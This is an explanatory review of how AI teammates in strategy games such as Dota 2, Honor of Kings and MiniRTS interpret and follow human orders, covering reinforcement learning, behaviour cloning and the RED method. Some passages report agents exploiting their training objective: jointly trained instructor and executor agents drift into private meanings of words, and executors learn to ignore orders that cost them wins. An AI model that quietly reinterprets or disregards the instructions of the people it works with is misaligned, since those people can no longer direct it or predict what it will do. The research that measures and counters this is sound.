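# How AI teammates in real-time strategy games interpret and act on human instructions

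## The games and what a player can tell an AI teammate

An AI teammate is a program that plays a video game on the same side as a human and controls its own character or units. In team strategy games, the human can give it instructions by marking the map, choosing a command from a menu, typing or speaking. The program then has to connect the instruction to the current state of the game, decide whether to follow it, and act, usually within seconds. Most research on this problem uses real-time strategy games or battle arenas.

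### Two kinds of game

In a real-time strategy (RTS) game, each side gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other, all in real time, without turns. StarCraft II is the best-known RTS game in AI research, but it has dozens of unit types and takes newcomers a long time to learn. *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) uses a smaller game, MiniRTS, with seven unit types in a rock-paper-scissors arrangement, where each type beats some others and loses to some. The map changes every game, and a "fog of war" hides enemy units that none of the player's units can see. A player has to decide whether to attack early or gather more resources, and whether to commit to one kind of army or first send a scout to find out what the opponent is building.

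In a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), each player controls a single character, called a hero. Two teams of five meet on one map, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the enemy base. Honor of Kings, published by the Chinese company Tencent, is among the most popular MOBAs. Its heroes fight along lanes that connect the two bases, past defensive turrets and waves of computer-controlled soldiers called minions, and they compete to kill monsters that strengthen the team. Dota 2, made by Valve, works the same way. Some researchers class MOBAs as a branch of RTS, but a MOBA player gives instructions to four teammates with one hero each, rather than to an army as an RTS player does.

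*Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu et al., 2023) divides what a player does into macro-strategy and micro-operation. Macro-strategy is deciding where to go and what to try to achieve over the next tens of seconds or minutes. Micro-operation is controlling the hero from moment to moment, which includes moving, aiming, dodging and using skills in the right order.

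Suppose a player drags a signal button onto the dragon's location on the small overview map, meaning "come and kill the dragon", while enemy minions advance up the top lane. A circle appears on the teammates' maps. In Gao and colleagues' example, the team has three humans and two AI agents. Killing the dragon is the better choice for two of the humans and one agent, while the third human and the other agent are more useful clearing the top lane. The circle doesn't show which teammates the call is for or how to fight the dragon, so each teammate has to work out whether it applies to their own hero. An agent can therefore fail at the macro level, by leaving a lane it should have cleared, or at the micro level, by going to the right place but getting killed in the fight.

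### Why instructions are hard to follow in real time

A Dota 2 match runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The paper's agent, OpenAI Five, chose an action on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 times a match, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. An agent that paused for two seconds to interpret a message would miss 15 decisions. At each decision, OpenAI Five picked from between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero, while a chess player has around 35 legal moves. Nine other heroes are also acting at the same time.

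OpenAI Five reacted to game events in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the roughly 250 milliseconds that Berner and colleagues give for typical human visual reaction. An AI teammate can therefore react fast enough, but it is hard to fit interpretation into a loop this fast, and the situation may have changed by the time the interpretation is ready.

Hidden information makes the meaning of an instruction harder to work out. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and a good player keeps guessing about the rest. If a player calls a retreat because three enemies have dropped out of sight, a teammate can't see the reason on the map. It must either have made the same guess about those enemies or trust the caller.

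The benefits of a plan also come late. OpenAI (2018), in its first description of OpenAI Five, pointed out that grouping up to attack towers means giving up gold that the heroes could have been collecting. A teammate who obeys such a call accepts a certain loss now for an uncertain gain some minutes later, so the call looks bad over a short horizon. A team whose members respond slowly to each other's calls is also vulnerable to a fast, coordinated attack. OpenAI Five beat human teams partly by massing its heroes and taking towers before the humans could organise a reply.

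### How the programs learn

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. Berner and colleagues define it as a function from everything the agent has observed so far to a probability for each possible action. For example, a policy might give a wounded hero facing two enemies a high probability of retreating and a low probability of attacking. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the numbers in that network. OpenAI Five had about 159 million of them.

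Reinforcement learning adjusts them by trial and error. The agent acts, the game returns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, give the standard quantity to maximise, the discounted sum of rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Small changes in γ can have a large effect. In the 2018 version of OpenAI Five, a reward 46 seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one when γ was 0.998. Raising γ to 0.9997 extended that time to five minutes.

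*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes Tencent's agent for Honor of Kings, later known as WuKong. Its designers chose five groups of rewards: collecting gold and experience, kills and deaths, damage, attacks on buildings, and winning. The agent earns a reward for helping a teammate to a kill, but not for the mere act of doing what a teammate asked. An agent trained this way therefore has no reason to pay attention to requests unless they help it earn the other rewards.

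Reinforcement learning needs opponents, and in self-play the agent is its own opponent. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. At first its heroes wandered about the map, but after some days they were following basic human strategies. By April 2019 the agent had accumulated about 45,000 years of play, always with copies of itself as teammates.

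Behaviour cloning instead trains a policy on recorded human games, raising the probability it gives to the action the human took in each situation. Hu and colleagues trained their MiniRTS models this way, on games in which one person gave instructions and another carried them out. The trained policy picks up human habits, good and bad, including habits of responding to instructions if the recordings contain any. Behaviour cloning can also be combined with reinforcement learning. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent AlphaStar learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning in what its developers called a league, a population of agents in which some trained specifically to beat certain others.

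### Commanding, signalling and taking advice

What counts as a good response to an instruction depends on who stands in what relation to whom.

A commander directs an army that has no goals of its own. Hu and colleagues set up their human games this way. The instructor planned and wrote orders but could not control any units, and the executor's explicit task was to carry out those orders, not to try to win. An executor who ignores an order in this setup has failed, even if the order was foolish.

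A player who signals to teammates in a MOBA has no such authority. All five players on a team want to win, but each controls their own hero, and several may call for different things at once. An agent can be right to refuse a call, as when it stays to defend the top lane while others kill the dragon. Obedience is therefore a poor measure of an agent, because one that answered every call would abandon its lane whenever a teammate asked. Gao and colleagues built a system for this kind of teamwork, in which humans and agents share a message format and a component selects which message each agent should act on.

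The program can also send messages to the human. The agent proposes a plan, or a language model puts advice into sentences, and the human decides. Bad advice does no harm if the player recognizes that it is bad, but may lose the game if the player does not, so the player's ability to judge the advice matters as much as its average quality. A single match can include more than one of these relationships. In Gao and colleagues' system, agents both receive and send calls.

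### Agents built to win

The best-known game-playing agents fit none of these relationships well, because their developers built them to beat people. AlphaStar played one against one, so it had no teammate to consult. OpenAI Five controlled five heroes, yet OpenAI gave their networks no explicit channel for communicating. Teamwork came from the reward. A setting called "team spirit", written here as τ, mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average:

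hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 during training. At 1, all five heroes receive the same reward, so a hero loses nothing by dying to save a more valuable one. The heroes also had little need for messages, because they ran identical copies of the network on nearly identical observations. The observations were so similar because a Dota 2 team shares its vision of the map. A human who takes one of the five places doesn't see the same things as the AI players or make decisions the same way.

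WuKong shows that an AI can play very well without being able to discuss its play with teammates. Ye and colleagues report that it won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against top-ranked members of the public. Human teams commonly open by spreading particular kinds of hero over the three lanes, but the AI team seldom did. A professional coach called its division of resources "a bit weird but effective". Opponents could study this unusual style and learn from it, but it is a handicap for a teammate in the middle of a match, because people usually guess what a silent partner is about to do by assuming that the partner plays like everyone else.

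Gao and colleagues concluded that all the leading MOBA agents of the time had no way to communicate explicitly with humans about macro-strategy. This already mattered in practice. Ye and colleagues mention a preliminary AI that took over the heroes of disconnected players, which put a learned agent on a team with up to four people who had not asked for one. Such problems belong to cooperative AI, the study of how to build AI systems that can work with people and with each other for their common benefit.

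### OpenAI Five with human teammates

Even so, an agent trained only to win turned out to be a tolerable partner. The World Economic Forum's *These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* (2018) noted that the bots kept cooperating when a human replaced one of them. The public demonstration came in April 2019, at the event where OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions. Dota 2 commentators Sheever and Blitz played against fellow commentators Capitalist and ODPixel, with three bots on each team.

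OpenAI (2019) described the result as a "rudimentary ability" to be a teammate. The company had considered a cooperative match the year before but dropped the idea because it assumed the bots would need dedicated training. The developers were surprised at how well the bots did without it. Testers said that they felt supported, learned from the bots and had fun. Sheever recalled that a bot-controlled hero "gave his life for me" and took it as a sign that the bot trusted her judgement. A plainer explanation is team spirit, since a hero's own death had counted for little in training whenever the team gained by it. The bot may have made the same sacrifice for any teammate in that position, whatever that teammate was planning.

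OpenAI then opened the agent to the public from 18 to 21 April. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) repeats the company's totals: 35,466 cooperative games, nearly five times the 7,257 competitive ones, and 30,937 human players. WIN.gg, an esports site, reports in *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* that 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode. It adds that OpenAI had switched learning off for the event, so the bots could not learn a partner's habits from one game to the next.

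This is weaker evidence about teamwork than the numbers suggest. When Berner and colleagues evaluated the agent against humans, they analysed the competitive games and left out the cooperative ones. The published totals count how many people played alongside the bots. They do not show whether a team with bots did better than it would have with human replacements, or whether the bots changed their behaviour when a human wanted something different. The favourable impressions come from testers whom the developer chose to quote. The episode does establish that strong play and a shared reward can produce useful teammates without any communication, which sets a baseline that a system for following instructions ought to beat.

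### Adapting without a message

An agent can also try to adapt to a partner by watching them. *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested this with partners who could not communicate in Team Space Fortress, an arcade game for two spaceships. One ship, the bait, flies close to a fortress and draws its fire. The fortress has to lower its shield to shoot, and the other ship, the shooter, then attacks from behind. The score is the number of fortresses destroyed per minute.

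Ni and colleagues prepared nine bait policies and seven shooter policies and recorded how well every pair did together. The right partner made a large difference. One of the baits managed 5.7 kills a minute with its best shooter and 1.8 with its worst, and that worst shooter did very well with most of the other baits. During play the agent compared the human's recent actions with each stored policy for the human's role, using the average

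(1/T) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is what the human did in situation sₜ, π is the stored policy and T is the number of recent frames. This is the same quantity that behaviour cloning maximises, put to use here as a measure of resemblance. The agent took the stored policy most like the human, looked up its best partner in the table and switched to that.

In a first experiment, with agents that did not adapt, teams scored higher the more closely the human resembled the agent's ideal partner (a correlation of 0.64 for humans playing bait and 0.83 for shooters). Ni and colleagues read this as support for the matching method, but it is weaker support than it looks, because resembling a stored policy may simply be a mark of playing well. Pairs of stored policies averaged 6.03 kills a minute, against 2.60 for pairs of humans in earlier research. A pilot study tested the method directly, with 22 usable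 records from human shooters and 25 from baits. Adaptive agents did slightly better than the best fixed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The agents with the longest memory, 800 frames or about 27 seconds, tended to do best. The game lasts only one minute, so that is a long time to spend learning what kind of partner one has. However long its memory, an agent that relies on watching can only pick up what a partner has already begun to do, so a player who wants to direct the team to the dragon before anyone has moved has to send a signal.

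## Turning a player's words into unit actions

When a player types "attack", the AI teammate has to work out which units the order is for, where they should go, how long the order lasts and what counts as completing it. Researchers use the term "grounding" for connecting words to the things and events in a particular game state.

Some instructions specify only part of what the units should do. Among those that Hu and colleagues collected for MiniRTS, "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" gives a number but doesn't say which peasant stays behind. "Make 2 more cavalry and send them over with the other ones" makes sense only to someone who remembers where the earlier cavalry went. "If attacked retreat south" requires no immediate action, but it stays in force until an attack comes or the player changes the plan. Other instructions contain almost no detail. The most common one in the collection, used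 527 times, is "Attack." "Defend base" appears 57 times.

### One order in two situations

Suppose a MiniRTS player has four archers, three catapults and a few peasants mining near the town hall (the main building). Catapults demolish buildings easily. Archers work best against dragons, which most units cannot hit.

The meaning of an order like "attack" depends on the state of the game. If the player types it when two enemy dragons are over the player's town hall, the archers should shoot the dragons, and the order is complete when the dragons are dead. The catapults can do nothing useful, and the peasants should probably keep mining. If the army has already killed the dragons and a scout has found the enemy town hall undefended, "attack" means sending the catapults across the map with the archers as an escort, and the order is complete when the building is destroyed.

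The right response to "defend the base" depends on whether enemies are nearby. When dragons are overhead, the order requires almost the same actions as "attack". When no enemy is in sight, it might mean keeping the archers at home or building a guard tower, and no event marks the order as complete. Following it also keeps units from making the march that would win the game.

Xu, Wang and Wu argue in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that nobody can write a precise reward for orders like these, because there are too many valid ways to obey them. The paper's supplement adds that "attack" orders often don't specify a target and that "defend" orders usually give no detail beyond fighting off invaders. But a program can learn from how people responded to such orders, and Hu and colleagues set out to record those responses.

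### Collecting orders from human pairs

MiniRTS is played on a 32-by-32 grid of grass and water, and only dragons can cross the water. Peasants mine resources and construct buildings, which produce the army. Spearmen beat cavalry, cavalry beat swordsmen, and swordsmen beat spearmen. A workshop can produce archers, dragons or catapults, so an enemy who sees one doesn't know which of these units to expect.

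Two people played each game as a team against a scripted opponent, with the roles of instructor and executor assigned at random. Both saw the same part of the map. The instructor could type anything, pause the game to think, and warn an executor who strayed from the orders. The executor could ask for a new instruction or a clarification.

Newcomers first practised as executors for a bot that issued a fixed list of instructions, while scripts checked that "build a barrack", for example, led to a barrack. Hu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to reach the standard within five games. They also removed games with fewer than three instructions or fewer than 25 unit actions. That left 5,392 games and 76,045 instructions, 50,669 of them distinct. The human teams won 58.6% of the games.

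An average game lasted 16 minutes and contained 14 instructions, or about one every 70 seconds. Each instruction led to roughly seven actions, so the executors had to work out many of the details themselves. The recordings therefore show how people fill in vague orders, but under easier conditions than a live match, because the instructor could pause the game. The executor could also ask what an instruction meant, which the program trained on these games had no action for doing.

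### The instructor and executor models

Hu and colleagues trained two neural networks by behaviour cloning. The instructor selects an instruction based on observations of the game, and the executor turns that instruction into actions for every unit.

The executor receives an encoding of the game state, which includes the terrain, what is visible, the number of units of each type in each cell, and each unit's health and current action. It also receives the last five instructions and how long ago each one came. The network weights and combines these instructions separately for each unit, so a peasant can continue to follow "keep scouting" while the army responds to a later "attack".

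Next, the executor decides whether all units should simply continue what they are doing. If not, it chooses one of seven action types for each unit: idle, continue, gather, attack, train a unit, construct a building or move. The last step is to choose a target, such as a visible enemy for an attack or a map cell for a move. The network represents the unit and its instruction together as a list of numbers u, and each possible target i as a list tᵢ. The probability of choosing target i is

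P(i) = exp(u · tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · tⱼ)

so the targets whose numbers line up best with u are the most probable. Training minimises

L = −log P(c) − (1 − c) Σₖ log P(aₖ)

where c is 1 if the human let all units continue and 0 otherwise, and aₖ is the action the human gave to unit k. The second term counts only when the human changed something. Hu and colleagues also cut out the idle frames between an instruction and the human's first response, so that the model would not learn to hesitate.

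This design uses the weights to determine which units act and the choice of target to determine where. It relies only on the age of each instruction and the decision to continue to determine how long they act, and has no explicit test of whether an order is complete. The executor carries on for as long as people tended to in similar positions, and the instructor decides when to issue a new instruction.

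The instructor scores the 50, 250 or 500 most common human instructions and picks one instead of composing a new sentence. Hu and colleagues also trained a version that can produce text word by word, but, as a reviewer of their paper pointed out, they used it only to rank instructions that people had already written.

### What the language added

Hu and colleagues compared four executors by playing each against a program that copied human actions without reading any instructions.

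| How the executor reads an instruction | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| As one symbol per whole instruction | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| As a set of words, ignoring their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| As words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

Half of the improvement, 8.4 of 16.7 points, appears even when each instruction is an arbitrary symbol, so that "build 2 archers" has no more in common with "build 3 archers" than with "retreat". Much of the benefit must therefore come from having a plan at all. This is probably because people in similar positions follow different strategies, and a program that copies their actions directly has to guess again at every step which strategy to follow. An instruction commits the units to one strategy for a while.

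The other half comes from reading the words in each instruction. Most instructions in the collection are unique, so a program that treats each as a separate symbol can learn almost nothing from them, while one that reads words learns something about archers from every sentence that mentions them. Reading words also made a longer list of instructions useful. Going from 50 to 500 instructions raised the win rate from 47.8% to 57.9% with an instructor that read words in order, but lowered it slightly, from 44.6% to 43.1%, with one that used whole-instruction symbols. Memory of earlier instructions helped too, as an executor that saw only the current one won just 52.9% of games.

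Word order matters less than the words themselves. Xu and colleagues later tested an executor that copied human play, with a separate agent taking over when there were no orders. It won 78.7% of its games when given well-chosen build orders. Shuffling the words in each order reduced this to 68.6%, and replacing half the words with random ones reduced it to 27.6%.

It is less clear that the plan had to be in language. One reviewer asked why Hu and colleagues had not used a small program as the plan, since it would be just as readable and would avoid the difficulty of understanding text. The experiments do not compare the two. The area chair who accepted the paper advised a weaker claim about compositionality, the way a sentence gets its meaning from its parts. Hu and colleagues called this structure "crucial" to learning in an earlier version of the abstract and "conducive" to it in the published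 one.

The executor often built the number of units it was told to, such as three dragons, but it sometimes acted without any instruction. Hu and colleagues attributed this partly to copying people who did the same and partly to a failure to learn how actions depend on instructions. The instructor sometimes ordered an attack with units it did not have, and the executor then played badly. When Xu and colleagues used the same instructor to direct their copied executor against a scripted opponent, the pair won 7.8% of games, fewer than the 12.3% the executor won with random orders.

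All of Hu and colleagues' win rates come from one model instructing another. These results show that a plan in words can help a program play, but not that a person can direct the program. One of the paper's reviewers wrote that a human evaluation would also be useful.

### Rewarding an agent when the game matches a sentence

A group led by the US Army Research Laboratory worked on the missing test for whether a command has been completed. *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (Waytowich, Barton et al., 2019) describes a model trained to judge whether a game state satisfies a command. *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (Waytowich, Barton et al., 2019) uses those judgements to train an agent.

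The task was BuildMarines, a StarCraft II exercise in which the agent must produce as many marines as it can in a limited time. It must build supply depots and then barracks before it can train any, and the game gives a reward only for finished marines. An agent that starts with random actions rarely gets that far, so it has little to learn from. Reward shaping adds rewards for useful steps along the way. A programmer normally has to write these rewards, but Waytowich and colleagues wanted people to be able to supply them by describing the steps in ordinary language.

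The method had four steps and used five commands: "select a worker unit", "build a supply depot", "build the marine barracks", "click on the barracks" and "train a marine unit".

1. A random agent played the exercise, and hand-written rules labelled the game states. If the number of screen pixels showing supply depots went up, for example, the rule marked "build a supply depot" as satisfied. This produced 10,000 states for each command. The researchers added 50,000 mismatched pairs and 50,000 states that fitted no command.
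2. One network converted each command into 256 numbers, and another did the same for each game state. Training minimised the average of (‖s − c‖ − y)², where ‖s − c‖ is the distance between state and command, and y is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for any other. Matching pairs ended up close together.
3. The researchers counted a distance below 0.5 as a match. By this measure the model was right on 95.6% of its training pairs and 80.4% of the test pairs.
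4. A reinforcement learning agent then received the commands in a fixed order. Each time the game state came close enough to the current command, the agent earned a bonus and moved on to the next one. It also received the numbers for the command and the state as extra input.

When training ended after 90 million steps, an agent without the bonuses was making about five marines a game, while the language-guided agent, which received them, was making more than 30. Waytowich and colleagues also trained an agent whose bonuses came directly from the hand-written rules. It learned faster, reaching 30 to 35 marines a game in the first 10 million steps, compared with 25 to 30 for the language-guided agent. The language-guided agent overtook it only after about 70 million steps.

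The gain over no shaping is large, but the gain over hand-written rules is little evidence that language helped. The language-guided agent had extra inputs that the rule-based agent lacked, and these alone could explain its late lead. Using language also didn't remove the need for programming, because the matching model learned from the rules it was supposed to replace. The model's accuracy was modest as well. About two thirds of the pairs were non-matches, so always answering "no match" would have been about 67% accurate.

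Waytowich and colleagues also trained an agent with reworded commands that the matching model had never seen, such as "construct a supply depot". The agent made 25 to 30 marines. This result is encouraging, but most of the new commands differed from the old ones by a single word, and the model already placed "choose a worker unit" in an ambiguous region between the groups of states.

Here the sentences guide an agent during training, and nobody tested whether a player could redirect it during a game. Each of the five commands also ends in a result that a simple rule can detect on the screen. "Defend the base" has no such endpoint, and an agent would not learn how long to stay in a matching state from a reward for reaching it.

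### Signals, menus and sentences

The format of an instruction determines how much of this problem is left for the program.

| Format | What it can express | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Map signal | A place, and that it matters now | Who should respond, what to do there, when to stop |
| Fixed vocabulary | Whatever goals the designer listed | Any detail or goal outside the list |
| Free language | Numbers, conditions, sequences, references to earlier orders | Whatever the player doesn't bother to say |

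A signal is quick to send and exact about location, but players use the same signal for many purposes. *Why players use pings and annotations in Dota 2* (2017) analyzed eight replays and surveyed 167 experienced players. It lists six motives for using pings (brief map signals) and drawings on the map. The players considered pings essential for winning, but not drawings.

With a fixed vocabulary, the designer can define each command in advance. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 16 commands a deadline and a measurable test of success. However, a fixed vocabulary limits what players can ask for. The list includes "offense" and "flank", but a player could not use it to request an attack on the northern tower with one catapult. Messages in Gao and colleagues'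 Honor of Kings system are built from a place, an event and a time limit, which allows more combinations while keeping each part explicit.

Players often use free language as if they were choosing from a menu, though it can express nearly anything. Hu and colleagues' 100 most common instructions include "Build a workshop", "Build workshop", "Make a workshop" and "Create a workshop", which were used 769 times in total and could be replaced by one button. For orders like these, free language adds work for the program and gives the player little in return. It is worthwhile for rarer orders that no designer would have put on a list, but these also have the fewest examples for the program to learn from.

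### What later work replaced

Later researchers kept the division between instructor and executor but changed how each one works. *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a pretrained language model as the MiniRTS instructor. They changed the executor more, because a program that only copies people also copies their mistakes.

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) started with Hu and colleagues' models, which had been trained to imitate human players, and trained the instructor and executor together by reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for winning. Against a set of scripted opponents, the win rate rose from 30.3% to 65.7%, and to 86.9% with three times as much training. But the words began to change their meaning, because the reward did not depend on using them in their ordinary sense. Told to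 build a swordman, the executor would sometimes build a spearman, which is slightly stronger in this game.

Jacob and colleagues use a game with two buttons, red and blue, to show how two agents trained together can reverse the meaning of words. The instructor sees which button is correct and sends "push red" or "push blue". Both agents earn a reward when the executor pushes the correct button. Let p be the probability that the instructor names the correct button and q the probability that the executor takes a message literally. Training changes p at a rate proportional to q − ½, and q at a rate proportional to p − ½. Suppose the executor starts out fairly literal, with q = 0.7, but the instructor is usually wrong, with p = 0.2. The executor does better by reversing what it hears, so q falls. Whenever p + q starts below 1, as it does here, the pair ends up winning every time with a code in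 which "push red" means blue and "push blue" means red. A person who gave this executor literal instructions would always get the wrong button.

To prevent this drift, they trained one executor with several instructors, each playing a version of MiniRTS with different unit strengths. Reading "swordman" as "spearman" may win games under one set of rules and lose them under another, so keeping the ordinary meaning is safest. In the button game, they proved that training on two opposite sets of rewards prevents the drift entirely, provided the executor starts out more literal than not and the instructors start out alike.

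In MiniRTS, training on several versions of the rules reduced executors' misreading of orders but did not eliminate it. Jacob and colleagues added up, over all unit types, the probability of building something other than the unit named, and the total fell from 2.98 to 1.98. They also paired each executor with the original instructor, which still used words as people had. The executor trained on one version of the rules won 48.4% of these games, and the one trained on several won 60.7%. Those figures may understate how well the executors understood the orders, since the original instructor also chose weaker plans. Xu and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by limiting how far the executor could move during training from the way people had responded to each order.

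## Following an order even when it is a poor one

Xu and colleagues set that limit because they wanted an executor that plays to win but still follows orders, even mistaken ones. They call this problem grounded reinforcement learning. In their example, only a few enemy units remain and an attack would finish the game, but the player types "retreat". An executor trained only to win would keep attacking, whereas they wanted one that would retreat.

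Writing a reward for obedience by hand is infeasible because there are too many valid ways to obey an order like "attack". Xu and colleagues instead tried to learn a reward from the human recordings (inverse reinforcement learning), but the resulting agent almost entirely ignored orders. When told to build dragons at the start of a game, it did so in 1.8% of trials. Giving the learned reward more weight only made the agent play worse.

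A program that copies people perfectly has a different weakness, because it also copies their mistakes. In one recorded game, a human executor told to attack targeted an undamaged enemy while a nearly dead one stood within reach. Xu and colleagues counted that the human teams won only 47.2% of the recorded games, even though their opponents were easier than the game's default. Hu and colleagues, who processed the recordings differently, counted 58.6%.

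### Winning within a limit

Xu and colleagues therefore combined the two. Their agent maximises

E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)], playing without orders

subject to

L = average of −log π(aₜ | oₜ, cₜ) over the human recordings ≤ δ

The first line is the expected total reward, where a win counts as 1 and a defeat as −1. The second is the behaviour-cloning loss, where aₜ is the action that a person took after seeing oₜ and receiving order cₜ. The policy π adds 0.69 to the loss if it gives that action a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gives it a probability of 0.05. The limit δ restricts how far the agent can depart from human habits.

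The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, which penalizes whatever the limit restricts. In an invented example, x is how far an executor has moved from human habits, its win rate in per cent is 50 + 20x − 5x², and its copying loss is 2 + x. With no limit, the best choice is x = 2, which wins 70% of games with a copying loss of 4. If the loss may not exceed 3, x can be at most 1 and the best win rate drops to 65%.

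To reach that answer by training, subtract a penalty with price β and maximise

50 + 20x − 5x² − β(loss − 3)

The best x is now 2 − β/10, so β = 10 gives exactly x = 1. At β = 5, x settles at 1.5, which exceeds the limit. At β = 15, x drops to 0.5, which needlessly lowers the win rate by about six points.

Nobody knows the right value of β in advance, but a program can find it by raising β when the loss is over the limit and lowering β when it is under. Starting at 0 and adding five times the excess each round gives 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on towards 10. Leenders and colleagues set a success target for each command and adjust a separate multiplier for each one in this way. They also cap the multipliers, and temporarily cut any that stays near its cap without improving obedience. Otherwise, a command the agent has not yet learned to carry out could distract it from the rest of the game.

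### How RED trains an executor

Adding the copying loss directly to the game objective can make training unstable, because the two pull the network in different directions on different data. Xu and colleagues instead alternate between them, a method they call reinforced demonstration distillation (RED).

1. Begin with an executor that copies human play. Reinforcement learning from scratch failed completely. To reduce the number of choices, the executor picks one action at each step and marks which units should perform it, while the others continue what they were doing.
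2. Let it play without orders against a medium-strength scripted opponent, and update it by reinforcement learning. Each round uses about 3.3 million steps of play.
3. Save games that it won, up to the size of the human training set, which has 634,799 steps.
4. Train it to copy both the human recordings, with their orders, and its own winning games.
5. Return to step 2, for a total of 40 rounds.

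Xu and colleagues kept the copying loss on unseen human games within 10% of the original copier's. They controlled it by adjusting the mix of human and self-played games in step 4, and the main version used no multiplier.

One way to train an obedient executor is to let it play without orders. Random orders usually hurt its chances of winning, so if it receives them during reinforcement learning, it learns to ignore them. Xu and colleagues trained one version with random orders and another with orders from Hu and colleagues' instructor model, and both ended up winning about as often with random orders as with none.

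Xu and colleagues point out a loophole in their objective. The reward applies only when there is no order and the limit only when there is one, so an agent could satisfy both by playing well when left alone and copying people's mistakes when given an order. They expected a single network to carry over some of its winning play when following orders, but they had no full theory of why it should, so they tested this expectation.

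### Win rates under good and bad orders

The experiment compared RED with four alternatives. "Pure RL" first learned to copy people and then trained only to win. "Learned reward" is the inverse reinforcement learning agent. "Switch" makes the loophole explicit by using one executor that copies people when there is an order and another that plays to win when there is none. "Joint" trained on both objectives at once with a fixed β. The well-chosen orders came from a script that could see the enemy's army and asked for units that beat it. The deliberately bad orders asked for units that lose to that army. Each figure is the percentage of games won, from 1,200 test games and three training runs.

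| Orders | Pure RL | Learned reward | Switch | Joint | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | 89.3 | 57.3 | 78.7 | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| None | 57.5 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 51.8 | 57.8 |
| Random | 53.3 | 47.9 | 12.3 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| From the instructor model | 43.6 | 48.9 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Deliberately bad | 15.9 | 35.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

RED beat Switch by 14 points when given good orders, so practice without orders did improve its play under orders. RED lost nearly every game when given deliberately bad orders, as an agent that follows orders should.

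The results for random orders are harder to interpret. RED won more often than Switch, which could mean that it carried out poor orders more skilfully or that it ignored more of them. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign of better play, but when a lower β raised the Joint agent's win rate with random orders from 28.9% to 34.3%, they took the increase as a possible sign of less obedience.

The scripted orders also cover only the easier part of the problem, which is mining and building certain units early in the game. Even the pure RL agent, which mostly ignored random orders, built the unit it was told to build in 82% to 99% of trials, depending on the unit. RED did so in 89% to 99%. There is no comparable score for "retreat" or "defend".

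Alternating between the two objectives also doesn't explain all of RED's lead over Joint. When Xu and colleagues let β adjust during training, Joint won 93.7% of games with good orders and 57.7% without orders, about the same as the original RED. The same change raised RED's win rate without orders to 61.2%. *Code for Paper Grounded Reinforcement Learning* includes the trained executors and the commanders, so other researchers can repeat the tests or play with the executors in a browser.

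### Unfamiliar orders

The training set contained 38,558 different orders. Xu and colleagues tested RED on orders outside this set by garbling the well-chosen ones. Its win rate fell from 92.6% to 81.1% when they doubled the length of each order by adding random words, to 77.9% when they shuffled the words, and to 61.1% when they deleted half the words. Replacing half the words with random ones lowered it to 56.7%, slightly below its win rate with no orders.

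Unknown words at the start of an order did little harm, and RED's win rate was still 91.7%. But when Xu and colleagues made every word unknown, it fell to 24.7%, less than half the rate without orders. An order the executor cannot read still affects its play, so a player who types in the wrong language would do better to send nothing. A game could prevent this by discarding messages that contain no known words. However, these tests only damage the wording of orders, and none includes an order for a manoeuvre that is missing from the recordings.

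### A language model as commander

A RED-trained executor can also take orders from a language model. In the MiniRTS case study of *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4 read a text description of both armies and wrote orders for two executors, which both started from RED's trained network and each controlled half the units. GPT-4 could order them to mine, construct a building or produce a number of units. If the enemy had five swordmen, for example, it might order a stable, which produces cavalry. A short program checked whether each order had succeeded, and GPT-4 revised the plan if one had failed.

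Across 100 test games, repeated with three random seeds, this system won nearly as often as RED did with scripted orders. That is encouraging for replacing the commander without retraining the executor from scratch, although GPT-4 had to stick to the same narrow kinds of order as the script. No human players took part. The method could not run in a live match as it stands, because after a failed order the program restarted the game and replayed it to the point where the plan went wrong. The results leave out those failed attempts.

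### Thirty volunteers

Xu and colleagues also tested four of the executors (RED, Switch, Joint and pure RL) with 28 undergraduates and two doctoral students, who could type any order they liked. The volunteers played with the executors in a shuffled sequence until they felt familiar with them, then ranked them by how well they followed orders. Each volunteer then played two games with each executor and tried to win, for a total of 60 games per executor.

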